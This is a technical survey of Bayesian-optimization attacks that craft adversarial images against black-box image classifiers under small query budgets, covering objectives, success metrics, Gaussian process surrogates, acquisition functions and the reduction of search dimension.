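# Bayesian optimization attacks on image classifiers under tight query budgets

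## What is the attacker trying to do, and why might only a few hundred queries be available?

An image classifier takes a picture and returns a label, often with a probability for every possible label. The best classifiers are neural networks, but pixel changes that a person would barely notice can make them return a wrong label. Researchers call a picture altered this way an adversarial example. An attacker with a copy of the network can compute these changes from its gradient, which describes how the output responds to a small change in each pixel. An attacker without a copy can only submit pictures and read the answers. Each submission is a query, and the network that answers is the target classifier.

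Bayesian optimization is a search method for problems where each trial takes substantial time or resources. It fits a statistical model called the surrogate, usually a Gaussian process, to the results so far, then uses the model's predictions and their uncertainty to choose the next trial. From 2017 onward, several groups applied the method to adversarial examples, reasoning that an attacker with only a few hundred queries should choose each one carefully.

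### What counts as a successful attack

*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) gives the definition that most of the field shares. A picture $x$ is a list of $d$ numbers between 0 and 1, one for each colour channel of each pixel, and the classifier assigns it to the class with the highest score. If the correct class is $y$, a second picture $\hat{x}$ is an adversarial example for $x$ when the classifier gives its highest score to a class other than $y$, all the numbers in $\hat{x}$ lie between 0 and 1, and the perturbation $\hat{x} - x$ is no larger than a limit $\epsilon$.

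Whether a perturbation is small enough depends on how its size is measured. The l-infinity norm is the largest change to any single number in the image. On ImageNet, a standard test collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the customary limit is 0.05, or about 13 steps on the usual 256-step brightness scale. The l2 norm is the Euclidean length of the perturbation, the square root of the sum of squared changes, and Andriushchenko and colleagues set that limit at 5. An ImageNet picture of 224 by 224 pixels holds 150,528 numbers, so an l2 limit of 5 allows a change of only 0.013 to each if the attacker spreads it evenly. Changing every number by 0.05 would give an l2 length of about 19. The l2 limit is therefore tighter on average, but the attacker can concentrate large changes on a few pixels, so success rates under the two limits measure different things.

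An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier outputs any wrong class. A targeted attack succeeds only if it outputs a wrong class chosen in advance, which is much harder. The attack in *Yet another but more efficient black-box adversarial attack* (Meunier, Atif and Teytaud, 2019) succeeded on nearly every image in both settings, but needed an average of 630 queries when untargeted and 6,662 when targeted.

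The attack also depends on what each query returns. In a score-based attack, the attacker receives the probabilities of all classes, while in a label-only attack, the attacker receives only the predicted class. Real services often fall in between, as Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*. Google's Cloud Vision service returned scores for a few top classes, and those scores did not add up to one, while Google Photos attached labels without scores.

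With scores available, the attacker can turn the search into the maximization of a single number. Shukla, Willmott and colleagues (2019), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Bayesian Optimization*, use an objective that goes back to Carlini and Wagner's work on attacks with full access:

$$f(\delta) = \max_{k \neq y} \log F_k(x+\delta) \;-\; \log F_y(x+\delta)$$

Here $F_k$ is the probability that the classifier gives to class $k$. The first term is the log-probability of the most probable wrong class, and the second is that of the true class. Because the logarithm is increasing, the difference is positive exactly when some wrong class is more probable than the true one, and the classifier then returns a wrong label. For example, if the classifier gives a picture of a wolf 0.70 for "wolf" and 0.20 for "husky", its second choice, the objective is log(0.20/0.70), or about −1.25. If a perturbation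 changes these probabilities to 0.40 and 0.45, the objective becomes log(0.45/0.40), about +0.12, and the attack has succeeded. Since the attacker keeps every perturbation within $\epsilon$, checking the sign of the objective is enough to tell whether the attack has succeeded.

The objective uses logarithms because classifiers tend to put almost all the probability on one class, which makes raw probabilities a poor guide, as Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2019) note in *On the Design of Black-box Adversarial Examples by Leveraging Gradient-free Optimization*. If the true class falls from 0.999 to 0.99 and a single rival takes up the rest, the plain difference in probability moves only from −0.998 to −0.98. The logarithmic objective moves from −6.9 to −4.6, a change that a statistical model can detect. For a targeted attack, Zhao and colleagues compare the log-probability of the chosen class with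 that of the strongest other class and try to close the gap. When the classifier returns only labels, an objective built the same way has just two possible values, 1 and −1, and almost every query gives the same one.

### Why the query budget may be small

A query budget is the largest number of queries an attack may make on one image before it counts as a failure. One reason for a budget is money. In 2018, according to Ilyas and colleagues, Clarifai's image-moderation service charged at least $2.40 per thousand predictions after the first 2,500, so an attack with a million queries would have cost about $2,400. Commercial services were also slow to respond and limited how fast customers could send requests.

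These reasons are strong at a million queries but much weaker at 10,000, which would cost about $24 an image at the same price. The usual justification for a limit of a few hundred is the risk of being noticed. In *Query-limited Black-box Attacks to Classifiers*, Suya, Tian and colleagues (2017) give the example of a spammer trying to get past a filter, where each query requires sending a real email and may lose the spammer an account. Ru, Cobb and colleagues (2020) similarly argue in *BayesOpt Adversarial Attack* that where an attack could do great damage, the defence system is likely to limit how often anyone can query it. Neither paper gives a figure for how many queries a defender would allow, so "a few hundred" is an assumption about the attacker's circumstances that is more plausible for some systems than for others.

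Most papers from 2018 and 2019 used budgets far larger than a few hundred queries. Ilyas and colleagues let their score-based attack run for up to a million queries. Meunier and colleagues allowed 10,000 for untargeted attacks and 100,000 for targeted ones, and Andriushchenko and colleagues describe 10,000 per image as standard. Shukla and colleagues asked what an attacker could do with 100 to 200, while Ru and colleagues allowed 1,000 on small images and 2,000 for targeted attacks on ImageNet. Shukla and colleagues ran the gradient-based attack of Ilyas and colleagues with batches of 100 queries, so a budget of 200 allowed only two batches.

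### Success rate and average queries

Almost every paper in this literature reports a success rate and an average number of queries. The success rate is the share of attacked images, or of image-target pairs, on which the attack succeeds within the budget, excluding images that the classifier already gets wrong. The average number of queries shows how quickly the attack succeeds, but papers compute it over the successes only, which causes problems.

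In a made-up example, two attacks each get up to 200 queries per image on ten images. Attack A fools four images after 20 queries each and fails on the other six, so its success rate is 40% and its average is 20 queries. Attack B fools the same four after 10 queries each and five more after 100 queries each, so its success rate is 90% and its average is 60 queries. B beats A on nine images and ties on the tenth, but its average is three times as high because the average counts only successful attacks, and B's includes five harder images that A failed on.

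Published query averages can mislead in the same way when they leave out failed attacks. *Prior Convictions* (Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry, 2018) compares the older gradient-based attack just mentioned with a version of its new attack that lacks some refinements. Under the l-infinity limit, the older attack averaged 1,735 queries and the new one 1,781, but the older attack failed on 22.2% of the images and the new one on 11.6%. On the images where the older attack succeeded, the new one averaged 1,214 queries, or 30% fewer. Ru and colleagues report a starker case on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, where a rival attack averaged only 154 queries but succeeded on 38% of attempts, while one of their own averaged 222 queries and succeeded on 87%.

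There are three ways around the problem, none of them perfect. The first is to average over the images that every method solved, as Andriushchenko and colleagues do for their l2 results, but this leaves only the easier images. The second is to count each failure as using the full budget. In the made-up case, this gives 128 queries for A and 74 for B, which puts them in the right order, but the figure depends on the budget. The third is to plot the success rate against the number of queries and read off the value at the budget in question. This is the most useful for small budgets because, as Shukla and colleagues remark, an attacker with so few queries would naturally use them all.

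### The rival attacks

The oldest family of attacks estimates the gradient, which the attacker cannot compute directly. The attacker changes the picture slightly in some direction, queries it, and divides the change in the objective by the size of the step. Doing this for one colour value at a time takes 268,204 queries to estimate a single gradient of Inception-v3, a common ImageNet classifier with pictures of 299 by 299 pixels. ZOO, which Chen and colleagues published in 2017, uses fewer queries by updating selected batches of coordinates, but Ru and colleagues still say it needs millions. NES, the attack of Ilyas, Engstrom, Athalye and Lin, steps in opposite pairs of random directions across the whole picture and averages the directions, weighted by the returned scores. AutoZOOM, by Tu and colleagues, also uses random directions, but searches a smaller space and enlarges the result to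 image size. Bandits, the attack in *Prior Convictions*, carries the old estimate forward because gradients at successive steps are similar (their cosine similarity is around 0.9). It also treats blocks of pixels as one because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar gradients.

*GenAttack* (2018), by Alzantot and colleagues, uses evolutionary search. It keeps a population of candidate images and creates each new generation by recombining and randomly mutating the better ones. Because this doesn't require gradients, it can also work against defences that rely on hiding them.

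Successful perturbations under an l-infinity limit tend to push nearly every number to the limit, up or down, and combinatorial search exploits this. Parsimonious, which Moon, An and Song published in 2019, therefore considers only the values $+\epsilon$ and $-\epsilon$. It divides the picture into a coarse grid of squares, looks for squares whose sign is worth switching, and then repeats this on a finer grid.

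Square Attack, by Andriushchenko and colleagues, uses random search, a technique from the 1960s. The attacker tries a random change, in this case to a square patch of the image, and keeps it only if the objective improves. Other papers use "random search" for a much weaker method, drawing unrelated points from the allowed region until one works.

### The first attacks with Bayesian optimization

In the first of these studies, Suya and colleagues compared their attack with that weaker kind of random search. They attacked spam filters using data on 4,601 emails, each described by 57 numerical features. They dropped two of the features because their method could handle only continuous values. They trained three filters on 3,500 of the emails, two support vector machines (a classical kind of classifier) and a small neural network, with accuracies between 91% and 94%. The attacker starts from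 a spam email and tries to get it past the filter, while keeping the sum of the absolute changes to the features below a limit $C$. At each step, a Gaussian process predicts the probability that the filter still returns the original label. The attacker then queries the point that looks best under an acquisition function, a score that combines the predicted value with its uncertainty. The search ends as soon as the label changes.

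Random search in this experiment drew points at almost exactly the distance $C$ from the original email, on the assumption that the largest permitted change is the most likely to succeed. It was allowed up to 500 queries and the Bayesian attack 50, but each failed Bayesian attack was counted as 500 queries. At $C = 10$, against the neural network, the Bayesian attack needed 16 queries on average and random search more than 400. Since each failure counted as 500, an average of 16 means that at most about 3% of the Bayesian runs failed. But the experiment used 55 features and compared the attack with a method that ignores the results of its earlier queries. Suya and colleagues called the experiments preliminary and left open whether the method would scale to images, since Bayesian optimization typically gets worse as the number of variables grows.

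Luis Muñoz-González studied image classifiers in a 2017 doctoral thesis at Imperial College London on using Bayesian optimization to evade machine learning systems. According to Shukla and colleagues, that work was limited to classifiers for MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each.

Zhao and colleagues went further in 2019 with BO-ADMM, which uses the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM) to split a hard problem into easier ones and solve them in turn. The attacker wants a perturbation that fools the classifier and is also small. The attack keeps two copies of the perturbation, one for each aim, and a penalty draws them together from round to round. A formula gives the best small copy without any queries. Finding the copy that fools the classifier does take queries, and this step can use either Bayesian optimization or, in a version named ZO-ADMM, random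 gradient estimates.

They tested both methods on 200 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, targeting all nine wrong classes for each image, for a total of 1,800 attacks per method and data set.

| Data set | Attack | Success rate | Queries to first success | l2 length | Largest single change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | BO-ADMM | 87% | 52.1 | 7.7 | 0.71 |
| MNIST | ZO-ADMM | 98.3% | 493.6 | 1.975 | 0.513 |
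| CIFAR-10 | BO-ADMM | 84.1% | 46.3 | 5.29 | 0.62 |
| CIFAR-10 | ZO-ADMM | 98.7% | 421 | 0.417 | 0.0392 |

Fifty queries is remarkably few for a targeted attack, but the perturbation sizes in the last two columns make the result much less impressive. Zhao and colleagues set $\epsilon$ to 1 in these tests, so any pixel could go from black to white. On CIFAR-10, the perturbations from the Bayesian version, BO-ADMM, were almost thirteen times as long as those from ZO-ADMM, and its largest single change was twelve times the 0.05 that other authors allow. Zhao and colleagues explain that the method lacks precise control over the perturbation. The size of the search is a likely cause. BO-ADMM works on every pixel value at once, 784 on MNIST and 3,072 on CIFAR-10, and its Gaussian process has a separate setting to fit for each from only about fifty observations. For ImageNet, which has hundreds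 of thousands of values, they report results only for ZO-ADMM.

In an appendix they also try a hybrid that uses Bayesian optimization to find a first adversarial example, then gradient estimates to shrink the perturbation. To reach the same l2 length, the hybrid took 380 queries on MNIST and 320 on CIFAR-10, while ZO-ADMM took 493 and 421. When the perturbations must be equally small, the hybrid therefore saves about a quarter of the queries, compared with the ninefold saving in the table.

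## How does a Gaussian process choose the next query?

After a few queries, the attacker has measured the objective only at the perturbations already tried. For every other perturbation, the Gaussian process gives a predicted value and a standard deviation. The popular acquisition functions use only these two numbers from the model, as *Practical Bayesian Optimization of Machine Learning Algorithms* (2012) points out.

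### A belief about an unknown function

*A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization* (Frazier, 2018) presents the Gaussian process as Bayesian reasoning about a whole function. Before the first query, the attacker does not know the objective's value at any perturbation, so they treat all the values as random. For any finite list of perturbations, the Gaussian process gives those values a multivariate normal distribution, which extends the bell curve to many quantities at once. A mean function gives the expected value at each perturbation, and a kernel gives the covariance between the values at any two perturbations. The covariance is larger for perturbations that are close together, so observing a high value at one point raises the prediction nearby and has little effect far away.

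Each query reveals one value, and the usual rule for conditioning a normal distribution updates the rest. Ru and colleagues first normalize the values they have observed, which lets them set the prior mean to zero. Suppose the attacker has made $n$ queries and collected the normalized answers in a list $\mathbf{y}$. The objective at a new perturbation $\delta$ then has a normal distribution with this mean and variance:

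$$\mu(\delta) = \mathbf{k}^\top K^{-1}\,\mathbf{y}, \qquad \sigma^2(\delta) = k(\delta,\delta) - \mathbf{k}^\top K^{-1}\,\mathbf{k}$$

Here $\mathbf{k}$ lists the covariances between $\delta$ and each earlier query, and $K$ is the $n \times n$ matrix of covariances among the earlier queries. The mean is a weighted sum of the observed answers, and queries near $\delta$ usually carry the most weight. The factor $K^{-1}$ corrects for overlap, so that two nearly identical queries do not count as independent evidence. The variance starts at $k(\delta,\delta)$, its value before any query, and falls by the amount the queries explain.

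Once the kernel's settings are fixed, the uncertainty depends only on where the attacker has queried, because the classifier's answers $\mathbf{y}$ do not appear in the variance formula.

The formulas return the observed value with zero variance at any point the attacker has already queried. This is correct for a classifier that always gives the same output for the same image. Frazier still advises adding a tiny number such as $10^{-6}$ to the diagonal of $K$, because the arithmetic becomes unstable when two queries are very close together.

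### The Matérn-5/2 kernel

Both Ru and colleagues and Shukla and colleagues use the Matérn-5/2 kernel, which describes fairly smooth functions. Shukla and colleagues write it with a separate length scale $\theta_i$ for each variable $i$:

$$k(\delta,\delta') = \theta_0^2\left(1+\sqrt{5}\,r+\tfrac{5}{3}r^2\right)e^{-\sqrt{5}\,r}, \qquad r^2=\sum_i \frac{(\delta_i-\delta'_i)^2}{\theta_i^2}$$

Here $\theta_0^2$ is the variance before any query, and $r$ is the distance between the two perturbations, with each variable measured in units of its own length scale. With $\theta_0 = 1$, the covariance is 1 at distance zero, 0.83 at half a length scale, 0.52 at one and 0.14 at two. If a variable has a very long length scale, changing it barely alters $r$, so it has little effect on the surrogate's predictions.

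As an example of the formulas, let $\delta$ be a single variable that runs from −1 to 1, where 1 is the largest change the limit $\epsilon$ allows. The prior mean is 0, and the prior variance and the length scale are both 1. The attacker has made two queries, which returned normalized values of −1 at $\delta=-0.5$ and +1 at $\delta=0.5$.

The two queries are one length scale apart, so their covariance is 0.524, and $K^{-1}\mathbf{y}$ is −2.10 for the first query and +2.10 for the second. The candidate $\delta=1$ is 0.5 from the second query and 1.5 from the first, so its covariances with them are 0.829 and 0.283. Its predicted mean is 2.10 × (0.829 − 0.283), about 1.15. The two queries reduce its prior variance of 1 by 0.718, to 0.282, so its standard deviation is 0.53.

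The candidate $\delta=0$ lies midway between the queries and has a covariance of 0.829 with each. The positive and negative answers cancel, so the predicted mean is 0. The queries explain 0.901 of the variance there, which leaves a standard deviation of only 0.31.

### Fitting the length scales

The formulas take the length scales as given, but the attacker has to estimate them from the same few queries. The standard tool is the marginal likelihood, the probability that a Gaussian process with settings $\theta$ gives to the observed answers. Its logarithm is

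$$\log p(\mathbf{y}\mid\theta) = -\tfrac12\,\mathbf{y}^\top K^{-1}\mathbf{y} \;-\; \tfrac12\log|K| \;-\; \tfrac{n}{2}\log 2\pi$$

The first term penalizes settings under which the observed answers would be surprising. The second penalizes flexible settings, which spread their probability over many possible sets of answers. Ru and colleagues evaluate a grid of 5,000 settings, run gradient ascent from the five best, and keep the settings with the highest marginal likelihood. They repeat this every five queries.

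With very little data, the procedure can go badly wrong. In the example, the log marginal likelihood of the two answers is −3.78 at a length scale of 1, −2.99 at 0.5 and −2.84 at 0.25, and it keeps rising slightly as the length scale shrinks to zero. This is because two opposite answers are most likely if neighbouring points are uncorrelated. A surrogate with that setting would predict zero, with full uncertainty, almost everywhere, and would be useless for choosing the next query.

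To correct such implausible fits, Frazier suggests putting a prior distribution on the settings and maximizing the marginal likelihood multiplied by that prior, as Shukla and colleagues do. A more thorough method averages the predictions over many plausible settings, but it requires sampling, which takes more computing.

### Scoring the candidates

The simpler of the two common scores is the upper confidence bound:

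$$\mathrm{UCB}(\delta) = \mu(\delta) + \kappa\,\sigma(\delta)$$

A candidate's score is an optimistic estimate of its true value. With the multiplier $\kappa=2$, which Ru and colleagues chose, the true value has only about a 2% chance of exceeding the score under the surrogate model. A candidate can score well because its predicted value is high or because its uncertainty is large, and a larger $\kappa$ gives more weight to uncertainty.

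Expected improvement scores each candidate query, as if it were the last, by how much it would raise the best value so far, $f^*$, on average. A result below $f^*$ counts as zero improvement, since the attacker still has the earlier point. Močkus proposed the idea in the 1970s, and Jones and colleagues made it popular in 1998. According to *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization of Expensive Cost Functions* (2010), expected improvement is more satisfying than an older score, the probability of improvement, because it also counts how large the improvement would be. Under the older score, a near-certain gain of 0.001 beats an even chance of gaining 1.

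The average has a closed form, which *Funneled Bayesian Optimization for Design, Tuning and Control of Autonomous Systems* (2016) gives for minimization. For maximization it reads

$$\mathrm{EI}(\delta) = (\mu-f^*)\,\Phi(z) + \sigma\,\varphi(z), \qquad z=\frac{\mu-f^*}{\sigma}$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution and $\varphi$ is its density. (The version printed in Frazier's tutorial is wrong when $\mu$ exceeds $f^*$.) The first term grows with the predicted gain and the second with the uncertainty.

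In the example, $f^*$ is 1. At $\delta=1$ the predicted gain is 0.146, or 0.275 standard deviations, and the expected improvement is 0.146 × 0.608 + 0.531 × 0.384, or about 0.29. The second term, which reflects uncertainty, contributes about 70% of that. The table lists both scores at five candidates.

| Candidate $\delta$ | Mean | Standard deviation | Upper confidence bound ($\kappa=2$) | Expected improvement |
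|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1.15 | 0.53 | −0.08 | almost 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.00006 |
| 0.5 (already queried) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 1.18 | 0.44 | 2.05 | 0.28 |
| 1 | 1.15 | 0.53 | 2.21 | 0.29 |

Both scores are highest at $\delta=1$, so either rule would choose the edge of the allowed range for the next query. Their rankings differ lower in the table. The upper confidence bound ranks the point at 0.5 above the untried middle, even though querying 0.5 again would give no new information. Expected improvement gives a queried point a score of exactly zero.

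The choice of acquisition function may matter less than how the length scales are fitted. Shukla and colleagues replaced expected improvement with the upper confidence bound, the probability of improvement and the plain predicted mean in turn, and found that their attack worked equally well with each. *How Many Initial Points Does Bayesian Optimization Need?* (Cheon, Odgers and colleagues, 2026) counted the queries, including random starting queries, needed to find the best point of a four-variable test function. With settings fitted by maximum likelihood, expected improvement needed 20.7 queries on average, the upper confidence bound 17.5 and the probability of improvement 20.5. With averaging over plausible settings instead, they needed 17.0, 17.0 and 17.8.

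### The whole loop

Bayes-Attack, the attack of Shukla and colleagues, puts these parts together in five steps.

1. Draw five random perturbations, query each one and record the objective.
2. Fit the Gaussian process to all the answers so far.
3. Find the perturbation with the highest acquisition score. This takes no queries, because the score comes from the surrogate. The score can have many separate peaks, and the standard optimizer that Shukla and colleagues use (L-BFGS, which follows the gradient uphill) finds a good one without any guarantee that it is the highest.
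4. Enlarge the chosen perturbation to image size, cut back any change larger than $\epsilon$, add the result to the picture and query the classifier.
5. If the objective is above zero, the attack has succeeded and stops. Otherwise add the new answer to the data and go back to step 2, until the budget runs out.

The last step, stopping at the first success, differs from ordinary Bayesian optimization, which uses its whole budget and then returns the best point it found. An attacker doesn't need a better adversarial example after finding one within the limit. GP-BO, the plain attack of Ru and colleagues, runs the same loop with the upper confidence bound and the same stopping rule.

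The attack stops when the original objective rises above zero, so normalizing the objective also shifts the success threshold. Suppose the two answers in the example were originally −3 and −1. Subtracting their average of −2 turns them into −1 and +1 and moves the threshold from zero to +2. At $\delta=1$ the surrogate predicts 1.15 with a standard deviation of 0.53, so the next query has about a 5% chance of success. At $\delta=0$ the chance is almost zero. Expected improvement measures progress over the best answer so far and does not use this threshold. The reasoning is that steady progress will eventually raise the original objective above zero.

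### Why the search heads for the edge

In the example, the attack chooses the edge partly because the answers were rising in that direction and partly because the uncertainty is larger there. The middle of the range is 0.5 from both earlier queries, while the edge is 0.5 from one and 1.5 from the other, and the limit allows no queries beyond the edge.

*Boundary Variance Inflation Causes Acquisition Bias in Gaussian Processes* (Bånkestad, Jarl and Sjölund, 2026) shows that this is a general property of kernels that depend only on distance. Part of the neighbourhood of a point near the boundary lies outside the allowed region, so on average fewer queries reduce the point's variance. At a corner, this happens along every variable at once. Since the variance does not depend on the answers, this bias toward the boundary is present whatever function the attacker is optimizing. In the example,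 the variance is the same at $\delta=-1$ and $\delta=1$, so only the predicted mean determines which edge the loop chooses.

A test of this pull toward the boundary used a function of two variables on a square and 10,000 different sets of starting points. With a multiplier of 2, the upper confidence bound placed its next query close to the boundary in 48% of cases after five starting points, 40% after ten and 15% after 25. A query chosen uniformly at random would land there about 16% of the time. The pull is strong while the surrogate has little data and fades as the predicted mean becomes informative. It also depends on the length scale. With a length scale of 0.25, the upper confidence bound in the worked example would peak at 2.24 near 0.8 and be only 2.12 at the edge.

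Most researchers have treated the pull toward the boundary as a defect. Siivola, Vehtari and colleagues (2017), in *Correcting boundary over-exploration deficiencies in Bayesian optimization with virtual derivative sign observations*, considered tasks such as tuning machine learning programs, where people set a generous search range and the best point is unlikely to lie at its border. Cheon and colleagues saw the extra queries add up in a three-variable problem whose best point was in the interior. Starting from a single random query, the search tended to visit the far corners before turning inward and needed about 94 queries in total. With 16 random starting queries, the total fell to about 76.

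Under an l-infinity limit, by contrast, the strongest perturbations usually do lie at the border. *Parsimonious Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Efficient Combinatorial Optimization* (Moon, An and Song, 2019) explains this by noting that the objective is roughly linear for small changes. A perturbation $\delta$ therefore raises it by about $\sum_i g_i\delta_i$, where $g_i$ is the gradient for the $i$-th number in the image. Each $\delta_i$ can vary freely between $-\epsilon$ and $+\epsilon$, so the sum is largest at a corner of the allowed box, where every $\delta_i$ is at the limit with the same sign as $g_i$. With $\epsilon=0.05$ and gradients of 2, −0.5 and 0.1, the best changes are +0.05, −0.05 and +0.05, which raise the objective by about 0.13.

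Real classifiers are not linear, but Moon and colleagues found that a gradient-based attack with full access to the classifier also ended mostly at corners when run on CIFAR-10 until it stopped improving. They saw similar results on ImageNet. The argument is specific to the l-infinity limit, because an l2 limit allows a ball-shaped region, which has no corners.

*Understanding Hidden Spatial Preferences in Bayesian Optimization* (Bånkestad and Sjölund, 2026) shows in a controlled experiment how much the preference for the boundary can help when the best point lies in a corner. The experiment uses a three-variable test function with several dips of the same shape, one deeper than the rest, and moves the deepest dip between runs. It compares the ordinary confidence-bound rule with three versions that reweight the uncertainty to weaken or remove this preference.

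| Location of the best point | Ordinary rule reached it | Reweighted rules reached it |
|---|---|---|
| Near a corner | 83% of runs | 17–33% |
| In the interior | 19% of runs | 50–69% |

Even in the corner case, the ordinary rule made slower progress early on because it visited one corner after another before refining the best of them. An attack might lose less time to this, because the best point in that test lay slightly inside the corner, whereas under the linear argument a strong perturbation lies exactly on it.

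Bayes-Attack's random starting queries are probably at the edge already, so they hardly need the pull to get there. Shukla and colleagues draw each starting value from a standard normal distribution and then clip the perturbation to ±0.05. A standard normal value falls outside that range 96% of the time, so nearly every value in those first queries should end up at the limit.

Moving each variable to the edge of its range fixes the size of each change but not its sign. A search over three variables has eight corners, and a search over 100 has about $10^{30}$. The variance does not depend on the classifier's answers, so the attacker has to choose among these corners using the predicted mean, which is based on a few dozen or a few hundred queries.

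## How is an image-sized search made small enough to model?

A 224 by 224 colour image has 150,528 pixel values, while researchers usually apply plain Bayesian optimization to about 20 variables. If the surrogate had a separate length scale for each value, the attacker would have to fit all of them from a few hundred query results. The attacker would also have to maximize the acquisition function over all of these values before every query. BO-ADMM, which searched every pixel value of CIFAR-10 images, had trouble keeping its perturbations small with only 3,072 variables.

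Other attacks search over a short list of numbers and use a fixed rule to turn the list into an image-sized perturbation. The length of the list is the search dimension. The rule can produce only a tiny fraction of all possible perturbations, so it helps only if enough of those fool the classifier.

### Why a coarse perturbation can still fool a classifier

The simplest rule gives every pixel in a square block the same change, which works to the extent that neighbouring gradients have the same sign. In the linear approximation, changing one number in the image adds its gradient times the change to the objective. Suppose a block of four numbers has gradients 2, 1.5, 1 and −0.5, and each change is limited to ±0.05. Choosing each change separately raises the objective by up to 0.05 × 5 = 0.25. Using +0.05 for the whole block raises it by 0.05 × 4 = 0.20, which is 80% as much with a quarter of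 the variables. But if the gradients were 2, −1.5, 1 and −1.5, they would add up to zero and the block would gain nothing.

Neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values, and Ilyas and colleagues expected the same of their gradients. To test this in *Prior Convictions*, they took 5,000 ImageNet images, replaced the gradient within each square tile with its average, and compared the result with the original gradient. They concluded that neighbouring pixels do tend to have similar gradients.

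The attacker doesn't need to match the gradient closely, either. In another experiment, Ilyas and colleagues changed every number in each picture by 0.05 in a single step, using the gradient's sign for a random 20% of the numbers and random signs for the rest. Half of the random signs were correct by chance, so about 60% of all signs were correct. The classifier then mislabelled more than 60% of 1,000 random ImageNet pictures.

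*Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation* (Guo, Frank and Weinberger, 2018) gives more direct evidence of how far an attacker can shrink the search and still find adversarial examples. It uses the discrete cosine transform, which rewrites a picture as a sum of waves and underlies the JPEG format. Low-frequency waves change slowly across the picture, so a perturbation built only from them is smooth. Guo and colleagues ran Carlini and Wagner's attack, which has full access to the classifier, and restricted it to the lowest frequencies. The table converts their average squared change per number into an approximate l2 length.

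| Share of frequencies kept along each side | Search dimension | Success rate | Approximate l2 length |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 150,528 | 100% | 2.0 |
| 1/8 | 2,352 | 100% | 3.2 |
| 1/16 | 588 | 95.5% | 4.9 |
| 1/32 | 147 | 56.0% | 4.8 |

With one sixty-fourth of the variables, the attack still succeeded on every image but needed a perturbation about 1.6 times as long. With 588 variables, the typical length was already close to 5, the l2 limit that Andriushchenko and colleagues use.

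This attack follows the true gradient, so the table shows that smooth adversarial perturbations exist, but not that an attacker could find them with a few hundred queries. Guo and colleagues therefore also added random noise of a fixed length to 1,000 images and counted how often it changed the prediction of ResNet-50, another common ImageNet classifier. Noise from the lowest eighth of the frequencies changed the prediction most often, and noise from the full image space least often. When they restricted two existing query attacks to low frequencies, NES needed about half as many queries, and the boundary attack, a label-only random walk, needed about a quarter as many.

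Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019), in *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, found that restricting perturbations to low frequencies did not generally make attacks more effective when the attacker had full access to the classifier. The restriction helped mainly against defended classifiers, which had been trained on adversarial examples that covered the low frequencies poorly. They also found that low-frequency perturbations take a less exhaustive search to find, which is the advantage that matters with a small query budget.

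### The design of Bayes-Attack

Shukla and colleagues use the block rule. Their surrogate models a small grid of numbers, and the attack enlarges the grid by nearest-neighbour copying, which gives each pixel the value of the cell that covers it. On ImageNet they tried ten grids, from 4 by 4 cells (48 values) to 18 by 18 cells (972 values), both with three colour channels. A cell covers 56 by 56 pixels in the smallest grid and about 12 by 12 in the largest. Some grids, such as the 7 by 7 grid with 49 values, have one value per cell, which the attack adds to all three colour channels. Separate values for each channel worked much better against ResNet-50 and VGG16-bn, a third ImageNet classifier, but made no difference against Inception-v3.

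For a small worked case, take a grid of 2 by 2 cells, a grey picture of 4 by 4 pixels, and a limit of 0.05. The acquisition function has proposed the four values on the left. Copying gives each value a 2 by 2 block of pixels, and clipping cuts the 0.08 back to 0.05:

$$\begin{pmatrix}0.08&-0.03\\-0.05&0.02\end{pmatrix}\;\longrightarrow\;\begin{pmatrix}0.05&0.05&-0.03&-0.03\\0.05&0.05&-0.03&-0.03\\-0.05&-0.05&0.02&0.02\\-0.05&-0.05&0.02&0.02\end{pmatrix}$$

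The attacker adds the 16 numbers to the picture. A top-left pixel of 0.40 becomes 0.45, while one of 0.98 would become 1, the highest value allowed. The attacker then queries the classifier and computes the objective from the returned probabilities. If the objective is −1.25, the surrogate receives one new data point, which pairs the four grid values, rather than the 16 pixels, with −1.25.

If every value is at its positive or negative limit, the 4 by 4 picture allows 65,536 patterns and the 2 by 2 grid allows 16. On ImageNet, even the smallest grid, with 48 values, allows about 3 × 10^14. The ImageNet grids have 48 to 972 variables, well above the 20 that Bayesian optimization usually handles.

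Most values in Bayes-Attack's random starting grids lie far beyond the clipping limit of 0.05. Cell values of 0.7 and 1.3 therefore produce the same pixels after clipping, but they are different inputs to the surrogate. In their 2021 attack, Shukla and colleagues avoid this by clipping each proposed grid before enlarging it and giving the surrogate the clipped values. Clipping first doesn't change the resulting image, because enlarging only copies each cell's value.

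Shukla and colleagues chose the grid size using a small set of validation images excluded from the final test. Those trials also query the target classifier, but the per-image budget doesn't include those queries. An attacker who can't make these extra queries has to guess a size or choose one during the attack, as GP-BO-auto-dr does.

### Which enlargement and which grid size

Shukla and colleagues compared several alternatives to copying on MNIST, attacking a small network that classified 99.5% of the test pictures correctly. They used 1,000 pictures and an l-infinity limit of 0.2. Two of the alternatives, bilinear and bicubic interpolation, enlarge the grid smoothly by blending the values of neighbouring cells. The tests also included an autoencoder, which is a neural network trained to compress a picture into a short code and rebuild the picture from it, and a variational autoencoder,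 which also learns a probability distribution over the codes. With either autoencoder, the attacker searches over codes instead of perturbations and decodes each one into a complete adversarial image.

Copying and the variational autoencoder did best, with similar success rates. Shukla and colleagues preferred copying because an autoencoder needs a large set of training pictures. They don't explain why copying beat the smoother interpolations, but the l-infinity limit may be the reason. If two neighbouring cells have the values +0.05 and −0.05 and the attacker enlarges them to four pixels in a row, copying gives 0.05, 0.05, −0.05 and −0.05, so every pixel changes by the maximum allowed. Bilinear interpolation gives 0.05, 0.025, −0.025 and −0.05, so the average change is only three quarters of the maximum.

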